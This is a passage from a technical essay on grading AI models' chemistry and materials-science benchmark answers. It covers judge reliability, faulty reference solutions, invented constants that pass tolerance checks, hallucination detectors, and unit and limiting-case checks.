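They conclude that a positive difference is a strong sign of self-correction. In their account, an advanced model that has to verify its work rechecks its steps, finds its errors and reaches the right answer. Weaker models lose points because some of their correct answers were lucky guesses.

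xVerify is a separate program that marks a finished answer. The model under test gets no second attempt, so it cannot raise its strict score after answering. The difference between its strict and xVerify scores therefore measures only how much the two graders disagree.

In both of the paper's examples, a grader accepted a doubtful or wrong answer. In one, xVerify accepted Grok-4's answer of −34.2 for a free energy whose reference value is 34.2. Xie and colleagues call the two answers chemically equivalent, but the sign of a free energy determines which way a reaction goes, so they are equivalent only if Grok-4 was describing the reverse reaction. If the values are in kJ/mol, then at 25 °C 34.2 means an equilibrium constant of about 10⁻⁶, and −34.2 means one of about 10⁶.

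In the other example, Gemma 3 27B answered $3.54 \times 10^{-24}$ where the reference is $3.548 \times 10^{-27}$. The answer is about a thousand times too large, but the tolerant check apparently accepted it because the absolute difference between two such tiny numbers is also tiny. Gemma then lost the point under xVerify because the tolerant check had been wrong, so this example is not evidence about lucky guesses.

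The differences between the strict and tolerant scores don't follow ability either. The strongest model, o3, scored lower under the strict grader on the full set but higher on the balanced subset, with 49.7 per cent against 48.0 under the tolerant grader. In a separate experiment at temperature 0, o4-mini scored 51.6 per cent under the tolerant grader and 45.3 under the strict one, while GPT-oss-120B scored 41.3 and 44.6. By the paper's reasoning, GPT-oss-120B can correct itself and o4-mini can't, although o4-mini scored higher under both graders.

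Some of the differences are also very small. The averages give every subfield equal weight, and polymer chemistry has only 12 questions, so one polymer answer moves a model's average in a single run by 1.2 points. The weighting can also change which model ranks first. When every question counts equally, Grok-4 leads with 49.7 per cent and o3 has 48.9.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how often graders like xVerify are right in *VerifyBench*. They collected the reasoning model QwQ-32B's answers to about 4,000 questions, roughly a quarter of them in chemistry, and had experts decide whether each answer matched the reference answer. They gave graders the same task. In chemistry, a larger version of xVerify that saw only the boxed answer agreed with the experts most often, on 96.48 per cent of answers. The small version that QCBench uses agreed on 94.77 per cent when it saw the whole solution.

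That is a good result, but an error rate of 5 per cent is larger than any of the differences in the table. The chemistry percentages fit a total of 995 answers, of which 343 were correct. On those numbers, the small xVerify rejected 12 correct answers and accepted 40 wrong ones. When it was allowed a longer output, it rejected 19 correct answers and accepted 34 wrong ones. Because it accepted more wrong answers than it rejected correct ones, it would have overstated QwQ-32B's score by 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points. Such lenient marking could account for Grok-4's entire gain, though xVerify may behave differently on QCBench's questions.

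General-purpose models are less reliable judges. Li and colleagues tested nine, giving them the full solution and allowing them to reason, and the models agreed with the experts on 75 to 93 per cent of chemistry answers. Larger models were not always more accurate, as Qwen3-14B reached 92.6 per cent and Qwen3-32B only 83.8. Li and colleagues didn't test Gemini 2.0 Flash, so its error rate in grading MatSciBench's formula questions is unknown.

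### Exact slots and faulty references

OmniMatBench's calculation questions have exact answer slots, so grading them does not require a judge. Claude Opus 4.7 had the best score in the test, 30.10 per cent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 28.66. Both were above the human baseline of 26.85. The baseline comes from two doctoral students with a materials-science background, who answered a random sample of the questions without computational tools and were marked the same way. Liu and colleagues caution that the baseline shows how strict the marking is, and that a model with a higher score has not surpassed human experts.

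Exact matching rejects almost all answers based on invented constants, but it also rejects many sound solutions. It rejected GPT-5.5's foam density of 0.037 g/cm³ because the reference answer was 0.036, though a 5 per cent tolerance would have accepted 0.037. It also rejected "9 h 40 min" because the reference answer was "9 hours 40 minutes".

Strict matching also depends completely on the reference being right. In one question, a round alumina bar with a radius of 1 cm lies on supports 10 cm apart and breaks at a stress of 400 MPa, and the solver must find the force at its middle. The bending moment there is $FL/4$ and the second moment of area of the bar is $\pi R^4/4$, so

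$$\sigma = \frac{FL}{\pi R^3}, \qquad F = \frac{\sigma\pi R^3}{L} = 12{,}566 \text{ N}.$$

GPT-5.5 answered 12,566.4. The reference solution divides by $3L$ instead of $L$, enters the stress as 400,000 pascals instead of 400,000,000, and gets 4.2 N. That is about the weight of 430 grams, too little to break a ceramic rod 2 cm thick. Liu and colleagues label GPT-5.5's solution a unit conversion error. Of the two formulas, only the reference's lacks a derivation, unless the 3 is a misprint.

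Another question gives a table of electric potential for DNA mixed with a positively charged polymer, and asks which ratio of polymer to DNA makes the charge neutral. The potential is −2.18 mV at a ratio of 1.493 and +3.99 mV at 2.987. It therefore crosses zero near 2, which was GPT-5.5's answer, but the reference answer is 1. In a third question, the calculation gives 0.01565, which rounds to GPT-5.5's answer of 0.0157, but the reference answer is 0.0156.

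Including the heat of reaction and the vacancy energy discussed earlier, five of the ten different GPT-5.5 solutions that Liu and colleagues print as errors have faulty reference answers. They chose these cases to illustrate kinds of error, so the proportion in the whole test may be much lower. Still, anyone counting inventions among answers marked wrong should first check a sample of the reference answers.

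### When an invented constant passes

Suppose a solver uses the right formula and invents one constant. Whether the answer passes depends on where the constant stands in the formula. The equation for diffusion in a solid has one forgiving place and one unforgiving one:

$$D = D_0\exp\left(-\frac{Q}{RT}\right).$$

Here $D$ is the diffusion coefficient, $D_0$ a constant of the material, $Q$ the activation energy (roughly, the energy an atom needs to jump to a new site), $R$ the gas constant and $T$ the temperature. If the solver invents a $D_0$ that is 4 per cent too high, $D$ is also 4 per cent too high and falls within a 5 per cent tolerance.

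Now suppose $D_0$ is correct, the true activation energy is 150 kJ/mol, and the solver invents 142.5. This is only 5 per cent too low, but at 1,000 K it multiplies the diffusion coefficient by

$$\exp\left(\frac{150{,}000 - 142{,}500}{8.314 \times 1{,}000}\right) = e^{0.902} \approx 2.5,$$

and the answer fails by a wide margin. Only an activation energy between about 149.6 and 150.4 kJ/mol would pass. The same calculation for other formulas gives the following limits.

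| Place of the constant | Example | Error in the constant that passes at 5 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplies the result | $D_0$ in diffusion | −5 to +5 per cent |
| Under a square root | Young's modulus in the resilience problem | −9.8 to +10.3 per cent |
| Cubed in the denominator | Cell edge in the density of a crystal | −1.6 to +1.7 per cent |
| In an exponent | $Q$ above, at 1,000 K | −0.27 to +0.28 per cent |
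| Cancels | $\sigma_0$ in the band-gap problem below | Any |

The guessed Young's modulus of 190 GPa in the resilience problem therefore passes, although it is 8 per cent too low.

A band-gap problem in *MatSciBench* has a constant that cancels. The conductivity of a semiconductor is 250 Ω⁻¹m⁻¹ at 20 °C and 1,100 Ω⁻¹m⁻¹ at 100 °C, and the solver has to find the band gap $E_g$, the energy that frees an electron to carry current. Conductivity depends on temperature as

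$$\ln\sigma = \ln\sigma_0 - \frac{E_g}{2kT},$$

where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant and $\sigma_0$ is a constant of the material that the question doesn't give. Writing the equation once for each temperature and subtracting removes $\sigma_0$:

$$E_g = \frac{2k\ln(\sigma_2/\sigma_1)}{1/T_1 - 1/T_2} = \frac{2 \times 86.2\times10^{-6} \times \ln(1{,}100/250)}{1/293 - 1/373} = 0.349 \text{ eV}.$$

A solver could claim that $\sigma_0$ is 1,000 Ω⁻¹m⁻¹ "from standard tables", carry it through both equations and still get 0.349, although the measurements imply a value of about 250,000. A value of a billion would give the same result. Because the final answer doesn't depend on the value of $\sigma_0$, even requiring an exact match would not detect the invented constant.

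The constant no longer cancels if the solver uses only one of the measurements. Then $E_g = 2kT_1\ln(\sigma_0/\sigma_1)$, and an invented $\sigma_0$ of 1,000 gives 0.070 eV, which fails. But because $\sigma_0$ is inside a logarithm, any value from about 177,000 to 353,000 gives an answer within the 5 per cent tolerance. An answer that uses the same invented constant can therefore pass or fail depending on the solver's method.

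The printed reference solution has a sign error. Its algebra is correct, but the line with the numbers has $1/373 - 1/293$, a negative quantity, in the denominator, so it gives an impossible band gap of −0.349 eV. The stated answer is positive, so the error doesn't affect final-answer grading.

Invented inputs can pass in the same way. Another *MatSciBench* problem concerns a ceramic with a Weibull modulus of 9, a measure of how closely the strengths of different samples cluster. At a stress of 250 MPa, 40 per cent of the samples fail, and the solver must find the stress at which 10 per cent fail. The correct answer is 209.8 MPa. A solver that ignored the given modulus and used 7 would get 199.5 MPa, and one that used 12 would get 219.2 MPa, both within 5 per cent of the correct answer.

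### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Liu and colleagues describe a model that reached the right answer using the wrong method. The question shows an Ashby plot, a chart that plots materials by two properties, and asks for the best material for an elastic hinge, given a yield strength and an elastic modulus. The solver only needs to find the material closest to those two values, which is polyethylene. The model instead treated the question as an optimisation problem, derived a criterion for ranking hinge materials, and still chose polyethylene.

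A grader that checked only the final answer would have given the model full marks. The model lost credit only because this question is in the part of the test that has marking points from experts, and one of those points is that this is not an optimisation problem. Engineers do use such criteria for hinges, so the error is closer to a misapplied formula than an invented one. However, a final-answer grader would just as easily have passed an invented criterion that happened to favour polyethylene.

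Errors can also cancel. The answer to one ChemPro question is the total number of atoms in one molecule each of CrO₂Cl₂, Na₂CrO₄ and CrO₅. The reference solution gives counts of 6, 7 and 5, which add up to 18. The correct counts are 5, 7 and 6, which also add up to 18. If a model had written this solution, it would have counted as correct under both of ChemPro's rules.

A correct final number is evidence against only those inventions that would have moved the answer beyond the tolerance. It is fairly strong evidence that the solver did not make up an activation energy, but no evidence about whether it made up a constant that cancels. A wrong number is weak evidence of invention because most wrong answers have other causes, as the 2023 count of GPT-4's errors showed. Sometimes the reference answer is wrong.

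This directly affects published hallucination rates. Zhang and colleagues looked for hallucinated content only in solutions that had already failed final-answer grading. Their count therefore omits every invention that left the final answer correct, such as an invented $\sigma_0$ in a solution that gives 0.349 eV. The number omitted is unknown because nobody labelled the solutions that passed.

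## Grading the steps against a reference solution

Step grading marks each step of a solution separately, so it can expose a false formula even when the final number is right. Specialists can do this by hand, but testing a dozen models on a thousand questions produces far more solutions than a few specialists can read. Researchers therefore usually use a language model as the judge, which compares each solution with the reference and looks for where they differ.

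### The labelling procedure in MatSciBench

Zhang and colleagues drew up their error categories by reading wrong answers themselves. They then had Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model from December 2024, assign the labels. It covered the wrong solutions of all five non-reasoning models under three ways of prompting, on questions that had a reference solution and no image. For each solution, the judge has these instructions:

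1. Read the question and note the given data, the required units and any hidden assumptions.
2. Read the reference solution and treat it as correct and complete, unless a note marks it as partial.
3. Read the wrong solution line by line and find the first point where its reasoning diverges from the reference.
4. Choose the one category that best explains the failure. If several fit, take the one behind the earliest error or the one with the largest effect on the answer.
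5. Return the number of the category and nothing else.

In the nickel oxide solution, the invented growth formula is both the earliest error and the largest, but the earliest error isn't always the largest. A solver might use 298 K where the question gives 300 K and later make up an activation energy, which is the larger error. The instructions don't rank the two criteria, so a grader could classify this solution under problem comprehension because of the temperature or under invention because of the activation energy.

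The last instruction makes the labels hard to check, because a category number alone doesn't show which line the judge treated as wrong, or why. The judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, also has to choose a label without writing out any working. That is demanding for a model that solved only 59.9 per cent of the questions without images, and 41.3 per cent of the hard ones, in the October 2025 results. The reference solution helps it detect that a formula is different, but not whether the formula is invented or only misapplied. It was also one of the five models under test, so it labelled its own mistakes.

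Hallucinated content was less common than the other error types. Gaps in domain knowledge and misread questions caused the most failures, followed by calculation errors. Zhang and colleagues show the shares in a chart but give no percentages in the text, so it is best to cite only the ranking. A revised version of the paper, for a conference in August 2026, tests Kimi K2 instead of Gemini 2.0 Flash. It also lists knowledge, calculation and comprehension errors as the main causes of failure, and does not include hallucination among them.

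That order is plausible, and it fits the 2023 count in which GPT-4 chose the wrong real formula more often than it wrote a false one. However, the October 2025 paper reports no comparison between Gemini's labels and human ones, and a few labelling mistakes can greatly change the rate of a rare category. DeepSeek-V3 got 347 of the 1,025 questions without images wrong. If the judge labelled 5 per cent of those as hallucinated, that would be about 17 solutions. Moving another 17 from the much larger domain-knowledge category would double the rate, and made-up constants could fit either category.

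### Marking points written by experts

OmniMatBench gives its judge more guidance. For each open question, specialists listed the concepts and reasoning steps that a good answer should contain, with notes on common errors. One question shows a machine that combines a twin-screw extruder with an injection unit. A correct answer has to say that the screws feed melted plastic into a chamber and the machine then injects it into a mould. The model's answer sounded competent, but it described ordinary extrusion and left out the injection. A judge could find this omission by checking the answer against the list.

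The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, counts how many key points an answer covers and calculates

$$P = \frac{N_{\text{correct}}}{N_{\text{pred}}}, \qquad R = \frac{N_{\text{correct}}}{N_{\text{gold}}}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Here $N_{\text{gold}}$ is the number of key points on the list, $N_{\text{pred}}$ is the number of points in the answer, and $N_{\text{correct}}$ is the number of key points the answer gets right. An answer that contains eight points and gets four of the five key points right has a precision $P$ of 0.50, a recall $R$ of 0.80 and an $F_1$ of 0.62. Claude Opus 4.7, the best model, averaged 0.481 for precision and 0.576 for recall.

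Low precision could be a sign of invented claims, but it is a poor measure of them because a true statement that isn't on the list lowers precision just as much as a false one. Liu and colleagues also define $N_{\text{pred}}$ as the number of "valid points" in the answer, without explaining whether a made-up claim counts as valid. If the judge leaves such claims out, they don't lower precision.

The judge was validated on 10 per cent of the open answers from each subfield by comparing its scores with those of experts who used the same key points. Agreement was measured with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two markers put the answers in the same order, and with the mean absolute error, which is the average size of the difference between the two scores.

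| Score | Rank correlation with experts | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.94 | 0.126 |
| Precision | 0.91 | 0.153 |
| F1 | 0.93 | 0.122 |

The correlations are high, but a judge that scored every answer 0.12 too high would still have a perfect rank correlation. The F1 error of 0.122 is more than three times the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 (0.443) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.406). Averaging over more than a thousand questions reduces random errors, so the ranking may still be sound, but it would not reduce a consistent bias in favour of one model's style.

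These results don't validate the detection of invented formulas. The experts and the judge agreed on how much of a list an answer covered, but an invented formula is on that list only if someone anticipated it in the notes on common errors. The sampled answers were also written explanations, while the inventions relevant here occur mostly in calculations.

For the calculations, OmniMatBench has formula traces instead. A trace records each formula in the reference solution, its inputs, the intermediate results and the final answer. A grader could compare a solver's formulas with the trace and flag any that have no counterpart. However, Liu and colleagues don't use the traces for scoring, so the steps in the calculations aren't graded, even though this part of the test has the best material for finding invented formulas.

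### Detectors trained to find errors

Another approach is to train a model to find errors without a reference solution. FG-PRM, an early example from 2024, consists of six classifiers, one for each hallucination type described earlier. Each classifier estimates the probability that a step contains its type of error.

Li and colleagues generated errors artificially because labelling enough real ones by hand would have been expensive. They started from correct solutions to problems in GSM8K (school mathematics) and MATH (competition mathematics). They used a language model to pick out steps where a given type of error could plausibly occur, then used Llama-3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, to rewrite those steps to include the error. This produced 12,000 training examples for each set of problems.

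On the artificial errors, FG-PRM was better than GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, which had only written instructions, at finding calculation errors and conflicts with the question, the instructions or earlier steps. It was worse at finding factual inconsistencies and fabrications. Li and colleagues attribute this to the larger models' greater factual knowledge. That seems right, because a small classifier can learn to recognise contradictions, but it would need to know a substance's true density to recognise a false one.

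FG-PRM is useful for choosing between solutions. When Llama-3-70B generated 64 solutions to each MATH problem, picking the one FG-PRM rated best gave the right answer to 57 per cent of the problems, compared with 48 per cent for taking the most common answer. But the evidence is all from mathematics, and there is little evidence about how often FG-PRM flags sound work as wrong, because the human-labelled test used 50 solutions for each error type and every one contained at least one error of that type.

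A newer detector, TokenHD, marks individual tokens, the words and parts of words that a language model processes. Min, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, trained it on mathematics problems that GPT-4o-mini had solved. Four other models, including GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, picked out the passages they considered hallucinated. The training label for token $i$ is a weighted average of their verdicts,

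$$\bar a_i = \sum_{k=1}^{4} w_k\,a_i^{(k)}, \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{4} w_k = 1,$$

where $a_i^{(k)}$ is the share of model $k$'s readings in which it marked the token. Min and colleagues chose the weights $w_k$ to match the labels of stronger models on a separate set of solutions, so a less reliable critic counts for less. They also gave hallucinated tokens extra weight in training, because these are rare and a detector could otherwise do well by marking almost nothing.

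The finished detector gives each token a score from 0 to 1 and flags those above 0.5. Scoring individual tokens could suit chemistry well, since an invented density takes up only a few tokens in a line that may otherwise be correct. The table shows results on two mathematics tests, scored against labels by GPT-5 and o3. The F1 scores are for solutions with errors, and the false alarms are the percentage of tokens flagged in solutions without errors.

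| Model | MATH-500, F1 | MATH-500, false alarms | AIME 2025, F1 | AIME 2025, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenHD, 0.6 billion parameters | 63.6 | 5.2 | 64.3 | 10.7 |
| TokenHD, 8 billion parameters | 64.6 | 1.3 | 68.9 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 49.5 | 0.2 | 48.9 | 0.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 55.1 | 0.2 | 56.2 | 0.7 |
| o4-mini | 71.4 | 0.1 | 76.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5 | 86.7 | 0.3 | 87.9 | 0.0 |

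Training made the small models much better at finding errors but also more prone to false alarms. In a correct 400-token MATH-500 solution, the larger detector would flag about five tokens on average and the smaller one about 21. These averages don't determine how many correct solutions get flagged, because the false alarms could be concentrated in a few solutions or spread across nearly all of them. The distribution matters to anyone counting the solutions that contain inventions.

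GPT-5's score is inflated because GPT-5 helped produce the labels. Even so, its F1 against the combined labels was only 87, so GPT-5 and o3 often marked different words as wrong. Human raters scored the quality of the mathematics annotations 4.63 out of 5.

Min and colleagues also tested the detector on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and on Olympiad physics, and report that it generalises well to other subjects. That is encouraging for catching errors of logic. They focus on these errors because, they argue, retrieval and search tools can largely deal with false facts. But an invented constant is a false fact, so a solution that gives steel an invented Young's modulus of 150 GPa and then calculates correctly contains no faulty reasoning for such a detector to find.

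The closest chemistry equivalent is *MolErr2Fix* (2025), a set of 1,193 annotated errors. A model has to name the type of each error, mark the words that contain it, explain it and correct it. But these are errors in descriptions of molecules, such as placing a group on the wrong carbon atom. A model can check such a claim against the structure of the molecule, whereas nothing in a typical kinetics question would contradict a made-up rate law. So a good score on MolErr2Fix is not evidence that a model can find invented formulas or constants in a calculation.

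### Sound methods marked as errors

A judge that looks for the first divergence from a reference solution will find one whenever the solver uses a different method. This can go wrong, as with DeepSeek-V3's solution to the copper-platinum problem. Zhang and colleagues reject its averaging of atomic radii because, they say, it neglects the difference in mass and density between the two metals.

The method is in fact a standard approximation, Vegard's law, in which the cell edge of an alloy changes in proportion to the fraction $x$ of atoms replaced:

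$$a = x\,a_{\text{Cu}} + (1-x)\,a_{\text{Pt}}.$$

DeepSeek-V3 used it to find that one atom in ten should be copper, then used the atomic weights to convert this to a percentage by weight, so it did not neglect mass. The reference solution is an approximation too, since it assumes that the volumes of the two metals simply add.

With lattice parameters calculated from the reference's densities, Vegard's law gives 2.63 per cent copper, compared with the reference's 2.83. DeepSeek-V3 got 3.49 mainly because it rounded the radius of platinum to 0.139 nm. The alloy's cell is only slightly smaller than pure platinum's, so the calculation subtracts two nearly equal numbers, which magnifies any rounding error. With a radius of 0.1387 nm, the same method gives about 2.6. The solution deserved to lose marks for precision rather than strategy. But even a careful solver would have failed with this method,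 because 2.63 is 7 per cent below the reference and the tolerance is 5 per cent.

The first divergence from the reference is also hard to locate, because a judge could reasonably choose any of several lines. DeepSeek-V3 calculates the cell volume as the reference does, brings in the atomic radius, then returns to the density equation and uses it circularly. It then names Vegard's law, drops it for lack of lattice parameters, and finally returns to it using radii.

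Sometimes the route is the same and only the presentation differs. Liu and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 for the mass fractions of the two phases, called γ and ε, in a copper alloy with 75 per cent zinc. The phase diagram gives 65 per cent zinc for γ and 79 for ε, and the lever rule then gives

$$f_\varepsilon = \frac{75-65}{79-65} = 71.4\%, \qquad f_\gamma = 28.6\%.$$

GPT-5.5 answered 30.0 and 70.0. Liu and colleagues conclude that it swapped or misassigned the distances in the lever rule. But the question doesn't specify which phase to list first, and GPT-5.5 writes the region as "γ + ε" in its working. If its answers are in that order, they are 30.0 per cent γ and 70.0 per cent ε. Their difference from the reference could then be ordinary error in reading the diagram, and both would pass at a 5 per cent tolerance.

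In a third case, the solver must find the stress at which a block in a rigid die yields under equal compressive stresses from two sides. GPT-5.5 derived the same formula as the reference but answered 967.7 MPa instead of −967.7 MPa. Liu and colleagues call this a conceptual error because compression is negative by convention. That is a fair reason to deduct a mark, but GPT-5.5 called the applied stresses compressive in its working, so it may have been giving only the stress's magnitude.

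The same thing can easily happen when a judge checks for invented formulas, although none of these three labels is "invented formula". A judge that doesn't recognize Vegard's law would probably label it "hallucinated content", because the relation appears in neither the question nor the reference. Liu and colleagues acknowledge a milder version of the problem for their open questions, where grading by key points may give too little credit to valid reasoning that the experts didn't list.

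### Inventions in the reference

When the reference solution contains a false relation, a judge that has to treat it as correct will mark the correct relation as an error. In the alumina bar problem, the reference has $3L$ in the denominator where the correct formula from mechanics has $L$. A correct solution would first diverge from the reference at this formula, and under the MatSciBench instructions the judge would have to call it a failure of knowledge or an invention. The same could happen to a solver who writes the band-gap denominator with the right sign. MatSciBench does have a category for solutions found to be correct, but a judge that treats the reference as correct has little reason to use it.

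The opposite mistake is harder to notice. A model that writes $3L$ and also makes the reference's unit error would get 4.2 N and pass. This could happen if the textbook or the test itself was in the model's training data. MatSciBench's judge checks only failed solutions, so it would miss this one, and a judge that checked every solution would find no divergence from the reference. A detector that works without a reference is therefore a useful second check, though a weaker one. If it flags a line that the reference also contains, someone should look up the formula.

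### Auditing a judge

Anyone who uses a model judge to count invented formulas and constants should first test it on solutions that people have labelled. Two specialists need a few days to apply the following procedure to a few hundred solutions.

1. Sample separately from the solutions that the judge labelled as inventions, the wrong solutions that it labelled as something else, and the solutions with correct final answers.
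2. Solve the questions independently and set aside any with a faulty reference.
3. Have both specialists mark every invented formula, constant and input without seeing the judge's labels. They should record the line and where they looked for a source, and then settle their disagreements.
4. Make the judge quote the line it objects to. Count a success only if it has both the right line and the right label.
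5. Calculate what share of the judge's reported inventions are real, what share of the real ones it found, and how often it raised an alarm on a sound solution.
6. Add some planted cases, such as correct solutions by an unusual route, correct solutions with one constant changed, and questions with a deliberate error in the reference.

Overall percentage agreement cannot replace the fifth step. If 5 per cent of solutions contain an invented formula or constant, a judge that never reports one still agrees with the specialists on 95 per cent of solutions.

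The results can also correct a published rate. Suppose a judge labels 20 of 347 wrong solutions as inventions, or 5.8 per cent. The specialists check all 20 and confirm 12. They then read a random 60 of the other 327 and find 3 inventions that the judge missed, which suggests about 16 among all 327. The corrected total is about 28, or 8 per cent, and the judge found fewer than half of them.

Sixty solutions are too few for a firm figure, though. Finding 3 in 60 is consistent with a true share of 1 to 14 per cent, so the corrected rate could be anywhere from 4 to 17 per cent. If the specialists read 200 and found 10, the range for the corrected rate would narrow to 6 to 12 per cent. The specialists should therefore spend most of their reading on the solutions in which the judge found no invention.

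## Checking units, limits and tabulated values

A reader can find many invented formulas and constants without a reference solution. A workable order is to trace every number to a source, check the units, test limiting cases, look up the constants and material properties, and recalculate the result. Tracing comes first because it produces a list of values to check later.

Suppose a substance A disappears at a rate proportional to the square of its concentration, with a rate constant $k$ of 0.050 M⁻¹s⁻¹, where M stands for moles per litre. The starting concentration $[\text{A}]_0$ is 0.100 M, and the solver has to find the concentration after 100 seconds. For this second-order reaction,

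$$\frac{1}{[\text{A}]} = \frac{1}{[\text{A}]_0} + kt = 10 + 5 = 15\ \text{M}^{-1}, \qquad [\text{A}] = 0.0667\ \text{M}.$$

A solver who uses the formula for a first-order reaction gets $[\text{A}]_0e^{-kt} = 0.100 \times e^{-5} = 0.00067$ M, about a hundredth of the correct value.

### Tracing the numbers

Every number in a solution should come from the question, a named table, a definition or an earlier line. The first-order solution passes this test because all three of its inputs are in the question. A solution that states "the literature value of $k$ is 0.040" fails, although its result, 0.0714 M, is only 7 per cent too high.

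Pure numbers also need a source. If the solver writes $2kt$ instead of $kt$, the result is 0.0500 M. Whether the 2 is correct depends on how the question defines $k$. It is correct if two molecules of A react together and $k$ describes how often they do so. Here $k$ describes how fast A disappears, so the 2 is wrong.

*An autonomous living database for perovskite photovoltaics* (2026) uses a program to check solar-cell data that a language model extracts from papers. The program searches the original paper for each extracted number and discards any it can't find. It also accepts rounded values, fractions and scaled units, so an efficiency of 21.3 per cent can match "21%" or "0.213" in the text. This flexibility avoids false alarms but makes accidental matches more likely. Even an exact match doesn't prove that the number belongs to the right quantity.

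Some tracing programs can fail to match quantities whose units have been converted. Zhang (2026), in *Symbolic Augmentation Closes a Canonical-Equivalence Blind Spot in Neural Fact-Checkers*, trained a small language model to compare the quantities in a summary with those in its source. The model recognised 96.7 per cent of correct summaries, but only 36.5 per cent when the units had been converted, such as from 95 °C to 368.15 K. Training on converted examples raised the second figure to 98.2 per cent. A rule-based program built on a unit registry had an F1 score of 0.54 on the whole task, compared with 0.95 for GPT-5.5 and 0.97 for Claude Opus 4.7.

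Those scores are for comparing two sentences. A calculation is harder to trace because it produces numbers that appear in no source, and the tracer has to follow each one back through the working. If there is no working, the number should count as untraced. *Grid-Mind* (2026), which describes a system for planning connections to power grids, reports an example in which DeepSeek-R1 gave the capacity of one connection point as "approximately 127 MW" without running the calculation tool. The verified limit was 3.9 MW. The system now scans answers for unsupported numbers, but it looks for fixed patterns such as a number followed by "MW", so it could miss a value in another format.

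### Checking the units

To check units, the reader writes the unit beside every quantity and carries it through the working. Quantities added together must have the same unit, exponents and the arguments of logarithms must have no unit, and the result must have the required unit. In the first-order solution, the exponent contains $kt$, which is 5 M⁻¹, so the formula is wrong for this $k$. In the second-order formula, $1/[\text{A}]_0$ and $kt$ are both in M⁻¹ and can be added.

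Programmers have long automated this procedure. *Incremental units-of-measure verification* (2024) describes a tool for Fortran programs that infers most units from a few that the programmer supplies. For the equation of a moving projectile, $x = \tfrac{1}{2}at^2 + v_0t + x_0$, the programmer has to supply units only for $a$, $v_0$ and $x$. However, checking units would not reveal a missing ½, because that factor has no units.

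Unit checks most often miss a missing or extra dimensionless factor. *Physics Reasoner* (2024) reports that language models often confuse Coulomb's constant, which sets the strength of the force between electric charges, with the permittivity of free space, $\varepsilon_0$. A unit check catches a direct swap because the two have reciprocal units. However, Coulomb's constant is $1/(4\pi\varepsilon_0)$, and a solver who forgets the $4\pi$ gets a force about 12.6 times too large, which the check doesn't catch because the result is still in newtons.

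A unit check can miss a wrong exponent in a rate law because the units of the rate constant depend on the exponents. For a reaction of order $n$, $k$ has the units M$^{1-n}$s⁻¹. If the solver wrongly decides that the order is 3/2 and writes $k$ as 0.050 M$^{-1/2}$s⁻¹, the units are consistent throughout and the answer is 0.0312 M. The reader can catch this by comparing the units of $k$ with those in the question. But if the solver has to fit $k$ to data, $k$ takes whatever units the exponents require, as it would in the wrong hydrogen-bromine law. Units also can't distinguish $k[\text{A}]^2$ from $k[\text{A}][\text{B}]$.

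A unit check also catches fewer errors when two inputs have the same unit. The modulus of resilience $U_r$ and Young's modulus $E$ are both in pascals, so $U_r^mE^{1-m}$ has the units of a yield strength for any value of $m$. The invented formula $(U_rE^2)^{1/3}$, where $m = 1/3$, therefore passes. An invented value with the correct unit, such as the rate constant of 0.040 M⁻¹s⁻¹, always passes.

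### Testing limiting cases

A limiting case is one where the answer is obvious without the formula. In the running example, the concentration must be 0.100 M at the start and approach zero after a very long time. The first-order formula meets both conditions, so a solution that uses it can pass this test even though it fails the unit check.

The test works better on DeepSeek-V3's invented formula for the growth of nickel oxide. Growth should stop when the oxygen pressure in the surrounding gas falls to the pressure at the boundary between metal and oxide, because nothing then drives the nickel outwards. Wagner's formula gives zero growth at that pressure, but the invented formula ignores the gas pressure and still predicts growth.

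Some invented formulas pass both the unit check and the obvious limits. Suppose a solver notices that $kt$ has a unit and removes it by multiplying by the starting concentration:

$$[\text{A}] = [\text{A}]_0\,e^{-k[\text{A}]_0t} = 0.0607\ \text{M}.$$

The exponent is now dimensionless, the concentration starts at 0.100 M and falls to zero, and the initial rate is correct, but the answer is 9 per cent too low.

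A reader who doesn't know the correct formula can still find the error by restarting the calculation halfway. The reaction rate depends only on the current concentration, so calculating 50 seconds and then another 50 must give the same result as calculating 100 seconds at once. The correct formula gives 0.0800 M after the first 50 seconds and 0.0667 M after the next 50. The invented formula gives 0.0779 M and then 0.0641 M, but it gives 0.0607 M when the 100 seconds are calculated at once.

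*CMPhysBench* (2025), a condensed-matter physics benchmark, recommends building unit checks, conservation laws and limit tests into how models generate solutions. Simple bounds are the easiest of these checks to program. *Infinite Problem Generator* (2026), which writes physics exercises automatically, discards a problem if its solution contains a negative mass or a coefficient of friction outside the range 0 to 1.

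A wrong bound can make a checker reject correct answers. Capping the coefficient of friction at 1 would exclude some correct values for rubber on a dry surface, and requiring a pH between 0 and 14 would exclude concentrated hydrochloric acid, whose pH is below zero. Requiring mole fractions between 0 and 1 and absolute temperatures above zero is safer.

### Looking up constants and properties

Universal constants are easy to look up because each has one recommended value. The international committee CODATA chooses these values, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes them online. A gas constant of 8.413 J/(mol·K) instead of 8.314 is therefore an error under any conditions. Comparing values requires converting them to the same units first, since 0.08206 L·atm/(mol·K) is the same constant.

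The measured properties of a material depend on its temperature, composition and structure, and on the measurement method. The Young's modulus of a single crystal of iron is about 125 GPa along the edge of its cubic cell and about 273 GPa along the body diagonal. A value of 150 GPa is wrong for ordinary steel, which consists of many small crystals in different orientations, but could be right for an iron crystal pulled in an intermediate direction. Checking whether a value is invented therefore requires a reference value for the same material under the same conditions, preferably from two sources.

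Sources also differ in their definitions. *Physics as the label for measuring and correcting materials reasoning* (Kurban, Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) compared two definitions of a stable material on 3,000 entries in the Materials Project, a database of calculated properties. The strict definition is the database's own label. The looser one allows an energy up to 0.05 electronvolts per atom above the most stable combination of phases. The two disagreed on 571 materials, or 19 per cent. A model that calls one of these materials stable may be using the looser definition.

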